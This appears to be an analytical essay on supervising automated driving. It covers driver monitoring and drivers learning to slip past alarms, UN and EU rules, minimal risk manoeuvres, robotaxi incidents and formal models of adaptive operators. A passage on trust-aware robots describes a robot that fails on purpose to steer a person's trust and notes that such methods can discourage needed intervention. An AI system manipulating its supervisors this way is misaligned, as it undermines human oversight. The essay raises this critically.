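Suppose a monitor catches about nine in ten inattentive moments and wrongly warns in 2% of attentive ones. If a driver is inattentive 10% of the time, then in every 1,000 moments the monitor catches about 90 of the 100 inattentive ones and gives 18 false alarms, so most warnings are justified. If a more careful driver is inattentive 1% of the time, it catches about 9 of the 10 inattentive moments and gives about 20 false alarms. About two in three warnings are then wrong, which can teach the driver to ignore them.

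Now suppose there are two kinds of inattention. The monitor misses 2% of long looks away, but 90% of the broken-up glances seen in San Antonio. Its overall rate of missed detections is the average over both kinds,

$$\beta = w_{\text{long}} \times 0.02 + w_{\text{broken}} \times 0.90,$$

where each $w$ is the share of inattentive moments of that kind. The next table follows a driver who is inattentive in 100 of every 1,000 moments throughout, but learns which kind triggers the alarm.

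| Per 1,000 moments | At certification | After some months |
|---|---|---|
| Long looks away | 90 | 40 |
| Broken-up glances | 10 | 60 |
| Inattentive moments missed | 11 | 55 |
| Inattentive moments caught | 89 | 45 |
| False alarms | 18 | 18 |
| Total warnings | 107 | 63 |

The rate of missed detections has risen from 11% to 55% with no change in the software or in how often the driver is inattentive. Warnings have fallen by about 40%, so a manufacturer that tracked only warnings would think the driver had improved. The fall in escalated warnings in the Tesla trial could mislead in the same way, because first-stage warnings were rising.

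The effect on safety can be large. Suppose a warning always restores attention in time, an inattentive driver the monitor doesn't detect always misses an automation failure, and everyone else misses 1% of failures. Drivers then miss about 2.1% of failures at certification and 6.4% some months later. All these figures are invented, and a real driver might shift less. A manufacturer could measure the shift by filming experienced owners, with their consent, and comparing the video with the monitor's classifications.

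### What regulators and rating bodies require

Requirements for monitors vary widely. UN Regulation 171, the United Nations' approval rules for Level 2 systems, makes driver monitoring with escalating warnings a condition of approval in the countries that apply it. The United States doesn't apply it and has no federal performance standard for monitors. The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) and the IIHS publish safety ratings, which manufacturers can ignore at some cost to their reputation. The NTSB summarises the other requirements:

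| Source | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU law | mandatory for new models since 2024 and all new cars since July 2026 | gaze monitoring and distraction warnings, including in manual driving |
| Euro NCAP, protocol of October 2025 | needed for top ratings | warning after 3 seconds of looking away, or 10 seconds in total within 30; only a 2-second look at the road resets the count; must detect phone use, including a phone held high on the wheel |
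| IIHS, protocol of March 2024 | rating | accuracy of eye and head tracking, detection of a phone-sized object in the hand, resistance to tricks such as a weight on the wheel |

Euro NCAP's rules address both weaknesses in Ford's monitor. The San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of his last 30 seconds, so the 10-second limit would probably have triggered a warning, unless he looked at the road for two full seconds in between. It is less clear whether another warning would have helped, because he had already received two and was looking back and forth between the screen and the road again within three seconds of the second.

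IIHS and the magazine *Consumer Reports* both rated BlueCruise favourably compared with other manufacturers' systems, but they disagreed about some of the vehicles they had both rated.

In 2020 the NTSB asked NHTSA to work with SAE to develop performance standards for monitoring systems. According to the NTSB, SAE showed little interest. NHTSA has continued its research and says it has the expertise to write the standards alone, but by March 2026 it had made no regulatory progress.

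### The European vote on Tesla's system

European governments must now decide whether to approve a more ambitious Level 2 system, which Tesla used to call Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and now sells in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, gave it preliminary approval in April 2026 and has asked for approval across the EU. That requires endorsement by 15 of the 27 member states, together representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Prior (2026), in *Tesla (NASDAQ*, counts 12 that have endorsed it.

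The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group in Brussels, objects in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that a committee meeting in private could allow hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads on the strength of one national approval. For driver monitoring, the types of road matter more than the approval process. A pedestrian can step out within a second or two, which leaves no time for a system that takes several seconds to establish that the driver isn't looking. Ford, by comparison, restricts hands-free driving to mapped motorways. City traffic does give drivers more reason to watch, though.

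Tesla has long argued, from its own mileage figures, that drivers who use its assistance systems crash less often than other drivers. That may be true, but people use these systems in easier conditions, which could also explain the difference. RDW's approval implies that it considers the system safe enough with a supervising driver. A comparison of crash rates in the first months can't show whether drivers still supervise the system properly after a year.

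Tesla has made one substantial concession by asking RDW to let the system exceed speed limits by at most 10% instead of 50%. RDW approved the change, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026). On a street with a 50 km/h limit, the maximum falls from 75 to 55 km/h, which shortens the braking distance from 36 to 19 metres at a braking rate of 6 m/s². Unlike a better monitor, a lower speed helps even when the driver isn't watching.

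The committee has discussed Tesla's assisted-driving system at two meetings without voting, according to *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (Faisal, 2026). ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), published on 1 December, says a vote is possible at the next meeting, on 15 December. Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the European Commission has confirmed Tesla must make further safety-related changes before the system can be approved across the EU.

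## Can the machine reach safety without a human?

A slower car does less damage when nobody is watching, but something still has to act when the automation fails. The car can provide this fallback itself by performing a minimal risk manoeuvre, usually a controlled stop, to reach a minimal risk condition. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, defines this condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash.

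In "minimal risk condition", "minimal" means the lowest risk the car can reach from where it is, which may still be high. BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in a British standards vocabulary, gives two examples. A car on a motorway with a minor sensor fault might pull onto the hard shoulder and stop gently, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged front sensor might halt at once. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) considers the term ambiguous even in SAE's definition of the levels.

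The main types of manoeuvre differ in how much of the car has to survive the fault.

| Manoeuvre | What must still work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in lane | brakes, their power supply, and enough steering to hold the lane | traffic from behind |
| Stop on the shoulder | the same, plus side and rear sensors and the ability to change lanes | the shoulder may be blocked or missing |
| Continue at reduced capability | a second set of everything needed to drive, perhaps at lower speed | a second fault on the way |

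The backup also has to be independent. Two computers on one power supply are no help when the supply fails.

### From takeover request to standstill

The United Nations rules for automated lane keeping, Regulation 157, show how a Level 3 car combines a human fallback with an automatic one. For a car that holds 95 km/h until it has to stop, the sequence looks like this:

| Time after the request | What happens | Distance covered |
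|---|---|---|
| 0 s | the car shows a visual signal, adds a sound or vibration, and keeps driving | 0 m |
| 4 s at the latest | the warning escalates and must include vibration | 106 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | the minimal risk manoeuvre starts and the hazard lights come on | 264 m |
| 16.6 s | the car stands still, if it brakes at 4 m/s² | 351 m |

The ten seconds are a minimum that gives the driver time to respond, and the regulation sets no deadline for starting the manoeuvre. The car should normally aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s², and a gentler stop takes longer.

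An unresponsive driver can also trigger the sequence. If the car can't confirm for 30 seconds that the driver is available, it gives a warning, and if the driver doesn't respond within 15 seconds, it issues a takeover request. A driver who passes out might travel for about a minute, or 1.5 km, before the car stops. This is much less alarming than at Level 2, because the system is responsible for the driving throughout.

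Two exceptions apply when ten seconds would be too long. If a collision is imminent, the car must perform an emergency manoeuvre, with full braking if necessary. The regulation defines an imminent collision as one that braking at less than 5 m/s² can't avoid. A car approaching a stationary lorry at 95 km/h reaches that point about 70 metres away. A car in working order should never get that close at that speed, since it must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle from any speed at which it operates.

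The other exception is a severe failure of the system or the vehicle, after which the car may start the minimal risk manoeuvre at once. In the earlier lorry example, a fault had disabled the automatic braking, so the manoeuvre would have needed a second way to apply the brakes. The car had none, which is the only reason the driver's 5.4 seconds matter.

The car should stop wherever the risk is lowest under the circumstances. A system that operates above 60 km/h has to be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, which demands a good view to the rear. If the rear sensors detect nobody in the next lane, the car must assume that a fast vehicle is just beyond their range. On a road with a 130 km/h limit, that vehicle is doing 160. The car should then move over only if the unseen driver wouldn't have to brake harder than 3.7 m/s². For a move towards a slower lane, signalled well in advance, the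 rear range needed is roughly

$$\frac{(v_{\text{rear}} - v)^2}{2 \times 3.7} + 0.5\,v.$$

This comes to 57 metres at 95 km/h, but 113 metres if the car has already slowed to 60 km/h. Braking first can therefore make it harder to leave the lane, even though it seems cautious.

After the stop, the system switches off, and the driver can't use it again until they restart the engine. This gives drivers a small reason to answer the takeover request. They need one because those who have learned that the car stops safely by itself may be less inclined to hurry.

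### The rules adopted in 2026

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving in general, including cars with no driver. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that an automated driving system must drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers will have to run audited safety management systems, record safety-relevant data and keep monitoring their cars on the road. Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States support the rules.

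UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month, but Regulation 185, the version for countries that use UN type approval, is still pending. According to a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, it counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. It therefore can't take effect before the end of January 2027.

The new rules distinguish features that need a "fallback user" from features that don't. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a software vendor, explains that a car with a feature that needs one must check that this person is ready before handing over control. If nobody responds, the car must reach a "mitigated risk condition" by itself. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes proposed guidance under which the car could stop in its lane, pull onto the shoulder, leave the motorway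 or drive to the nearest parking space, but the rules don't prescribe which.

This flexibility is reasonable, since the best place to stop depends on the fault and the road, but it relies heavily on the manufacturer's safety case. A session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* likewise says that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests. In April, SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) maintained that both kinds of feature must aim for a safe and lawful stopping place. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that the drafters dropped an explanation of how the two kinds' fallbacks should otherwise differ because the question was too unsettled, and left it for the next phase of work.

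The market for conditional automation remains small in late 2026. Mercedes and BMW have stepped back, and China has given only conditional approvals. China's new mandatory standard will apply to new models from July 2027 and to all models from July 2028. If the driver of a Level 3 car doesn't take over, the standard requires the car to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre and to be capable of changing lanes while doing so, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

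The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles allow a car that people can also drive manually to switch between manual and automated driving only at a standstill. This avoids the takeover problem because nobody has to regain awareness of the road and start steering at motorway speed, but the car has to handle every failure until it has stopped.

### Transferability

If the machine is its own fallback, a safety argument needs evidence about how well that fallback works. Shinde and colleagues propose a measure called transferability, similar to the controllability classes ISO 26262 uses to rate drivers' reactions. It covers whether a Level 4 or 5 vehicle switches to its fallback within the fault-tolerant time interval and without creating new hazards. That interval is roughly the time between a fault and the harm it could cause if nothing intervened.

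They ask for every success rate to come with a record, or "evidence tuple", that states the conditions under which the rate holds. The next table explains the record's eleven entries with an invented example, in which a car's main computer loses its cooling and will overheat after 30 seconds.

| Entry | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $o$ | operating conditions | motorway, dry, daylight |
| $f$ | type of fault | loss of cooling |
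| $s$ | scene when the fault occurs | light traffic, shoulder clear |
| $m$ | type of manoeuvre | stop on the shoulder |
| $\tau_{\text{FTTI}}$ | time available | 30 s |
| $t_{\text{detect}}$, $t_{\text{init}}$ | time to detect the fault and to start the fallback | 1 s, 2 s |
| $t_{\text{MRC}}$ | time to reach the minimal risk condition | 18 s |
| $z_{\text{stop}}$ | where the car stopped | fully on the shoulder |
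| $\hat p_{\text{succ}}$, CI | success rate and its confidence interval | 998 of 1,000 tests; at least 99.4% with 95% confidence |

The evidence then supports one of four classes. As with controllability, 0 is the best.

| Class | Fallback | Typical end point |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | seamless, with full redundancy | a minimal-risk location, reached consistently |
| T1 | reliable but degraded | the shoulder or another safe harbour |
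| T2 | partial or uncertain | a controlled stop in lane |
| T3 | undefined or unachievable | none, or one that creates unacceptable new risk |

The most useful part of the proposal is the gap between the class engineers designed for and the class the evidence supports in a particular scene:

$$\Delta T = T_{\text{achievable}} - T_{\text{designed}}.$$

A positive gap means the car performs worse than the manufacturer's design claim. With a gap of one class, the manufacturer has to qualify the claim, test more or restrict where the car may operate. With a gap of two classes, the claim is invalid for that scene unless the design or the permitted conditions change.

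### A blocked shoulder

Suppose the car in the example has a designed class of T1, and its cooling fails beside three kilometres of roadworks where barriers close off the shoulder. The backup works, but the car can only stop in its lane, which makes the class T2 and the gap one. If the car would stop just behind a blind bend with fast traffic approaching, T3 is more appropriate and the gap is two, even though the electronics are the same in all three scenes.

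An average success rate can hide stretches of road where the car can't reach a shoulder. If roadworks block the shoulder on 5% of the road, the car reaches a shoulder in about 95% of failures overall. That figure understates its chances on the open stretches and greatly overstates them at the roadworks.

The manufacturer could forbid automated driving where there is no shoulder, or let the backup drive on to the end of the roadworks. At 60 km/h, driving on takes three minutes. If the backup fails once in 10,000 hours, its chance of failing on the way is one in 200,000. If a failure then would be about as harmful as being hit while stationary, stopping in the lane is better only when the chance of being hit is below that. On a busy motorway the chance is probably not that low, which is a good argument for paying for a backup that can keep driving.

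Machines are easier than drivers to test repeatedly. To support a 99.9% success rate with 95% confidence, a manufacturer needs 2,995 tests without a failure. Staging that many emergencies with human participants would be impractical, but a test rig can inject the same fault thousands of times, and the repetition doesn't change how the fallback responds. The results still apply only to the scenes tested.

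The classes are untested, however. Shinde and colleagues call them non-normative, leave the pass thresholds for others to calibrate and report no trial on a real vehicle. Three of the six authors work for Torc Robotics, a self-driving subsidiary of Daimler Truck, and two for other companies, so the industry is largely proposing how to grade itself. To their credit, Shinde and colleagues don't want a good class to lower the safety integrity level a system must meet. They also reject evidence from the simulations used to train the system, because it can learn to satisfy a measure without becoming safer.

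### When stopping causes the harm

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software mistook the crash for a side impact and began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to about 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software and told the regulator that, without the change, a similar collision could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

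Pulling over normally ranks above stopping in lane, but here it was much worse. The choice of fallback manoeuvre depends on the car's diagnosis of what has happened, which is most likely to be wrong in a collision. Tests of the fallback should therefore include wrong diagnoses as well as broken parts.

Stopping in a traffic lane can also be deadly. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two Teslas that were stationary in motorway lanes in October 2025, one in Florida at about 9:25 pm and one in Arizona just after 3 am. Other vehicles hit both from behind, and both Tesla drivers died. Tesla's reports to the US regulator confirm that a driver assistance system was engaged, but the company redacted the description of each crash and the software version. The crashes show how dangerous a car's position can be after an in-lane stop, but they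 aren't evidence that a minimal risk manoeuvre went wrong, because outsiders can't tell whether the system, a fault or the driver stopped the cars.

Many cars can also stop at the same time. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco on 20 December 2025, some of Waymo's robotaxis stalled at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo said its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Because each car's behaviour was cautious, a safety argument that examined one car at a time would have missed the problem.

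Regulators may not hear about some unsafe stops. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a submission on the draft UN rules from April, notes that manufacturers must report a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition when one is necessary. They don't have to report that the car reached it in an unsafe place or conflicted with other traffic on the way. A car that was supposed to stop on the shoulder but stopped in a live lane could then count as a success. Measuring the gap between designed and achievable fallback requires data on these cases.

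### Other drivers and remote staff

An automatic stop shifts part of the driver's job to other people. On a motorway, the next driver has to notice and avoid the stationary car. Someone approaching at 95 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to respond and brakes at 6 m/s² has to recognise the danger from 98 metres away, less than four seconds before impact. That driver may also be relying on automation, as the Ford drivers in San Antonio and Philadelphia were.

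Shinde and colleagues allow for this with a second rating, predictability, which grades how well other road users can anticipate what the vehicle will do. They require the vehicle's intention to become clear before other road users have to commit to a response, with enough time left to respond. Poor predictability worsens the combined rating by one or two classes. A fallback rated T1 becomes C3, the worst controllability class, if other road users can't tell what the vehicle is doing. The analysis therefore needs a model of human behavior again, this time for people the manufacturer can neither train nor monitor.

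Rescue crews and passengers also take on some of the work. In 2023, San Francisco's fire department recorded dozens of cases of robotaxis obstructing its crews. Under the EU rules, a person on board may ask a stopped car to move to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h. A remote operator may make the same request, order a minimal risk manoeuvre, or confirm one that the stationary car proposes, but may not drive the car.

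There is little public evidence on the workload of remote staff, and most of it comes from the companies. In November 2023 Cruise said that its cars were receiving remote help 2% to 4% of the time, with one worker for every 15 to 20 cars. At those rates, a worker would be busy 30% to 80% of the time. Cruise also said that staff answered nearly all requests within three seconds. After answering, the worker still has to understand the scene, just as a driver does after looking up from a film, and the three seconds don't include that time.

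A team with plenty of spare time on an ordinary day can be too small when many cars request help at once. Suppose 20 workers each need 30 seconds to handle a request. A hundred requests spread over an hour take up 4% of their time. If the same hundred arrive at once, the last cars wait two minutes before anyone looks at them. A power cut, a flood or a faulty software update could cause such a surge, so a safety argument can't treat the requests as independent.

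Remote workers also make mistakes. In January 2024 a Waymo car ran a red light in San Francisco after a remote worker wrongly told it to proceed, and a moped rider fell while trying to avoid it. Someone who confirms hundreds of harmless requests in a shift is in much the same position as the programmers who approved almost everything their AI agents asked for. Robotaxi companies could measure the resulting miss probability in the same way, by occasionally inserting a simulated request that staff should refuse into an ordinary shift.

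## Can a proof cover an operator who changes?

A robotaxi company that measured its remote staff's miss probability would have to measure it again after improving its cars, because the staff might then check less carefully. A formal proof can go out of date in the same way.

A proof about a system $S$ covers only the set $\mathcal{H}$ of operators in its model. But using $S$ changes the operator. If the changed operator, $H(S)$, is outside $\mathcal{H}$, the proof is still valid, but its assumption about the operator is false, so it guarantees nothing about the system in use.

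An example with invented figures shows how much this can matter. Suppose a system needs one intervention per 1,000 hours and its operators miss 2% of them. In 100,000 hours, operators need to intervene 100 times, and harm occurs twice. Engineers then make the system ten times more reliable. The operators now go 10,000 hours between interventions and come to miss 30% of them. Over the same 100,000 hours, they need to intervene only ten times, but harm occurs three times instead of twice.

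More generally, suppose engineers make a system $k$ times more reliable, so the rate of situations needing intervention falls from $\lambda$ to $\lambda/k$, while the miss probability rises from $p$ to $p'$. Harm falls only if

$$\frac{\lambda}{k}\,p' < \lambda p, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \frac{p'}{p} < k.$$

Reliability that improves $k$-fold helps only if misses rise less than $k$-fold. In the example, misses rose fifteen-fold and reliability only ten-fold.

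If operators miss 2% of cases, that probability can rise at most fifty-fold, to 100%. A system more than fifty times as reliable as the original therefore causes less harm even if nobody watches it, leaving aside harm from needless interventions. Smaller improvements are dangerous if they are big enough to make people stop watching.

### A range of possible drivers

An engineer can make the premise more robust by proving safety for a range of operators instead of one. Sadigh, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues did this for people in a driving simulator in *Data-Driven Probabilistic Modeling and Verification of Human Driver Behavior* (2014). They recorded each driver's steering while a camera tracked posture and an app prompted the driver to answer calls and texts. For each stretch of road, they used the recordings to estimate how often that driver would stay in the right lane, move to the left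 lane or leave the road.

These estimates give a Markov chain, a model that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Since limited data can't determine the probabilities exactly, Sadigh and colleagues replaced them with sets of possible values, which makes the model a convex Markov chain. Software then calculates the highest probability of leaving the road for any values in those sets. (A convex Markov decision process adds choices, such as whether the car issues a warning.)

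In results for three drivers, distraction made leaving the road more likely, though by different amounts. A model without uncertainty looked too optimistic, and one with a simple interval around each probability looked too pessimistic. A model using sets based on how well each value explained the data gave results in between.

The intervals cover errors in measuring the driver, but not later changes in the driver's behavior. For a measured probability $p_0$ and a confidence level $c$ between 0 and 1, the interval runs from $c\,p_0$ to $(2-c)\,p_0$. At 95% confidence, a measured 2% gives an interval of 1.9% to 2.1%. Even at zero confidence, the upper end is only 4%, so the interval could never cover an operator whose probability rises from 2% to 30%. An analyst could widen the interval by hand, but would need evidence about how wide to make it. Sadigh and colleagues also left for future work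 the case of an attentive driver who later becomes distracted.

More recent driver models have a similar limit. *Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses a simple Markov chain to describe how drivers' preferred level of automation changes during a scenario. Such a chain has no memory beyond its current state. It can represent a driver relaxing over several quiet months only if the state includes a record of those months, which makes the model larger.

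### Trust as a hidden variable

Instead of allowing for any change within a range, a modeller can try to describe how the operator changes. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, did this for a person and a robot clearing a table together. When the robot reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or step in. The team scores points for the result:

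| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person steps in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Can of fish | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 0 |

If the robot succeeds with the glass with probability $q$, leaving the robot alone is worth $3q - 9(1-q)$ on average, which is positive only when $q$ is above 75%. A person who trusts the robot too much lets it break glasses, and one who trusts it too little does work the robot could have done.

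The model represents trust as a single number $\theta$ on a scale from 1 to 7, which changes after each outcome $e$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \alpha_e\,\theta_t + \beta_e + \text{noise}.$$

Chen and colleagues estimated the constants from 222 people who watched videos of the robot online and rated their trust after each object. The robot can't observe trust, so it infers trust from whether the person steps in, then chooses the actions with the best expected score over the whole task. A reliable robot moves the bottles first to build trust and the glass later. In tests with 201 people online and 20 with a real robot, people stepped in less often than with a robot that went straight for the glass. If the robot is likely to break the glass, the best strategy can include dropping a bottle on purpose, so that an overly trusting person steps in when the robot reaches for the glass.

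This is a promising idea for supervised automation, because it treats the operator's alertness as something the machine's behaviour affects. But few car failures are as harmless as a dropped water bottle, and the method maximises an average score without limiting the probability of harm. Since the robot scores zero when the person steps in, it often gains by raising trust. That is fine if the scores include all the harm a failure can do, but if they leave some out, the method will favour actions that discourage people from intervening when they should.

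People also differ in how their trust responds to a system's performance. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) fitted individual trust models to 51 participants who supervised a robotic system. It classed 59.2% as ambivalent about the system's performance, 32.6% as pessimistic and 8.2% as optimistic. If "optimistic" means, as it seems to, that trust rises more after a success than it falls after a failure, a model of the average person will mispredict trust in the people most likely to stop watching the system.

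Formal methods can include trust too. *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik, 2019) develops a logic for statements such as "A will eventually trust B with probability at least $p$ to complete the task". Its motivating example is a fatal Tesla crash, which Huang et al. attribute to over-trust. In their model, trust depends on everything that has happened so far. This is realistic, but it makes the general problem undecidable, so no algorithm can answer every such question. They identify restricted versions that software can check. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) combines a formal task specification with a model of a supervisor whose decision to take over depends on trust that is not directly observed.

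A formal analysis can include an operator who adapts if the modeller restricts how the operator can change. The reliability of the result then depends on how accurately the equations describe trust. Both the table-clearing and motion-planning models use a questionnaire to measure trust, and questionnaire answers are a weak guide to how closely people monitor a machine.

### A controller that warns in time

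Li, Sadigh and colleagues, in *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems*, also from 2014, take the operator's response time $T$ as given and have software construct a controller that warns at least that far ahead. The method has five steps:

1. The software tries to construct a fully automatic controller that meets the specification whatever other traffic does.
2. If there is none, it works out how traffic could force a failure, and draws the possible sequences of moves as a graph.
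3. It removes the part of the graph that is too close to failure to leave the driver $T$ steps.
4. In the rest, it finds the cheapest set of moves that together block every route to failure. The cost of a move depends on how likely it is to lead to failure and how long the driver would have to be in control.
5. In use, the car drives itself until traffic makes one of these moves, and then issues a takeover request.

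In their example, a car has to keep another car in view on a small grid of road squares, and a third car may cut in between. With $T$ set to one step, the software found three moves to watch for. The car can follow by itself unless one of them happens, in which case the driver gets at least one step's warning.

The proof depends on $T$ being right. If $T$ is three steps and drivers come to need five after a quiet year, the warning can come two steps too late. The method also assumes that drivers who take over in time handle the situation correctly, so it doesn't cover those who do the wrong thing.

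Li and colleagues want the controller to disturb the driver as little as possible, so their calculation penalizes each request the controller makes to the driver. But the calculation leaves out the possibility that long periods without requests make drivers slower to respond. The controller that disturbs drivers least while remaining safe for a given $T$ could therefore lead to drivers who need a longer $T$. For the guarantee to last, $T$ must be at least as long as the response time of drivers who are used to the controller designed for that $T$.

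### Assumptions that the car can withdraw

If engineers can't keep the response time from changing, they can make it an explicit condition of the guarantee. In such a contract, the system guarantees a property as long as a stated assumption holds. Software checks the assumption during operation, and the system stops relying on the assumption when it fails. The controller of Li and colleagues already does this for traffic. It monitors its assumptions about other cars and hands over to the driver when one fails, but it doesn't monitor any assumption about the driver.

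A contract about the driver might assume that the driver can take over within five seconds, and require the car to slow or stop if that no longer seems true. Halin and colleagues, whose framework would adjust the automation to the driver's state, cite work by Herzberger and colleagues on a "diagnostic" takeover request. It uses the driver's response to predict whether the takeover will be risky. This is a better test than measuring gaze because it checks the response the guarantee depends on. But the result is available only after the car issues the request, and Halin and colleagues say that so far such work only gains reaction time.

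Nobody can check a miss probability from a single drive, so checking that assumption requires data from many cars. Suppose the contract assumes that owners miss at most 5% of failures. The company reviews failures in batches of 100 and withdraws the assumption if owners missed ten or more. If the true rate is 5%, the company will withdraw the assumption by mistake in about 3% of batches. If the rate has risen to 15%, it will withdraw the assumption after a single batch about 94% of the time.

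However, such a batch contains about 15 real misses, and people may have been hurt in some of them. The company could instead issue unneeded takeover requests at safe moments, but these would measure only how drivers respond to a request and would provide no data on failures that the car doesn't detect.

Withdrawing the assumption also requires a safe alternative. If the car can always stop safely by itself, it hardly needs the driver's help in an emergency. Otherwise, it shouldn't hand over control in an emergency to a driver it has just classified as unready, but the company can still disable the feature before the next trip.

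### When fixing the model changes the operator again

A company could also respond to change by measuring its customers, updating the operator model, redesigning the car, and repeating this until the model fits. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* proposes a similar loop with its simulated driver, but acknowledges that the loop may never converge and doesn't use it in its case study.

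Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a theory of when such loops settle. A prediction is performative if it influences what it predicts. If a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default, it charges a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely. Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ the distribution of outcomes $z$ when people use that model, and $\ell$ the loss from a wrong prediction. A model $\theta^*$ is performatively stable if

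$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta^*)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

A stable operator model is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. It would still describe the operators after they had adapted to a car built on it.

In the opening example, the original car needs 1,000 interventions per million hours and owners miss 2% of them, so harm occurs 20 times. The company wants to cut this to two. Suppose, more optimistically than before, that the miss probability rises only with the square root of reliability, so a car 100 times as reliable has ten times the miss probability. In each round, engineers take the latest measured miss probability and build a car just reliable enough to meet the target if that probability stays the same.

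| Round | Assumed miss probability | Interventions needed per million hours | Actual miss probability | Harm per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 100 | 6.3% | 6.3 |
| 2 | 6.3% | 32 | 11% | 3.6 |
| 3 | 11% | 18 | 15% | 2.7 |
| Eventually | 20% | 10 | 20% | 2.0 |

The operator model is stable at 20%. To cut harm by a factor of ten, the company has had to make the car 100 times as reliable. If misses instead increase fifteen-fold with each ten-fold improvement in reliability, as in the opening example, harm first rises to 30. The process then settles only when owners miss everything and the car meets the target without them.

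Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if the loss function is well behaved and people respond weakly enough to changes in the model. If they respond too strongly, retraining may never converge. In the paper's simplest example, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half, and 1 whenever it predicts less, so no prediction is stable, and retraining alternates between predicting 1 and predicting 0.

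Adding or removing an alarm could similarly make the operator model that prompted the change inaccurate. If the model describes drivers as inattentive, engineers add a strict alarm and the drivers start paying attention. The updated model describes them as attentive, so engineers remove the annoying alarm and the drivers stop paying attention.

Farina and Perdomo (2026) show in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that even when no single model is stable, a company can choose at random among several models whose mixture is stable on average, however people respond. Common learning algorithms produce such mixtures. But stability on average gives little support to a safety argument. In the alternating example, a stable mixture consists of predictions just above and just below one half, each of which is wrong by about one half every time.

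Even this result doesn't fully carry over to systems that make a series of decisions. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, studies systems whose choices affect both what happens next and how good the outcome is, which is closer to the case of a car whose driver adapts. For these systems, some mixture is always stable in the weak sense that no small change to the system's behaviour would look better. But Mandal constructs a case in which, for every mixture, some quite different behaviour would look clearly better.

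### Stable and unsafe

A stable model can also be the worst one available, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, proved. In a simple version of their example, using a model $\theta$ between −1 and 1 produces the outcome $0.75\,\theta$, and the loss is $-\theta z + \tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2$. Once people have responded, the loss is therefore

$$-0.75\,\theta^2 + 0.5\,\theta^2 = -0.25\,\theta^2,$$

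which is lowest at either end of the range and highest at zero. But retraining multiplies $\theta$ by 0.75 each time. A company that starts at 1, one of the best choices, moves to 0.75, then 0.56, and finally to zero, the only stable point and the worst choice of all. Every update improves the fit to the latest data and makes the real result worse.

An operator model could correctly predict that drivers won't watch the road because the company has built a car that gives them no reason to. An accurate operator model makes the proof's premise true, but engineers still have to show that the resulting rate of harm is acceptable.

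Miller and colleagues recommend first estimating how people respond to different models, then choosing the model with the best outcome after they respond. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) pursues the same goal for systems that make a series of decisions. In the alarm example, the company would keep the alarm because it would know that drivers are attentive only while the alarm is there.

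The original theory also assumes that people respond to the same model in the same way every time. But drivers who are careful in a car's first month can be careless by its twelfth. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the response depend on the population's current state as well as the model, and showed when retraining still converges. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) goes further and lets the response itself change over time, so the model's target can keep moving.

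### Does a worst-case operator make proof impossible?

A sceptic could object that if people can change unpredictably, a proof has to allow for any behaviour, including steering into a wall, and then no system that shares control with a person is provably safe. Li and colleagues describe the same difficulty with traffic, where too few restrictions on other cars can lead the software to conclude that no safe controller exists.

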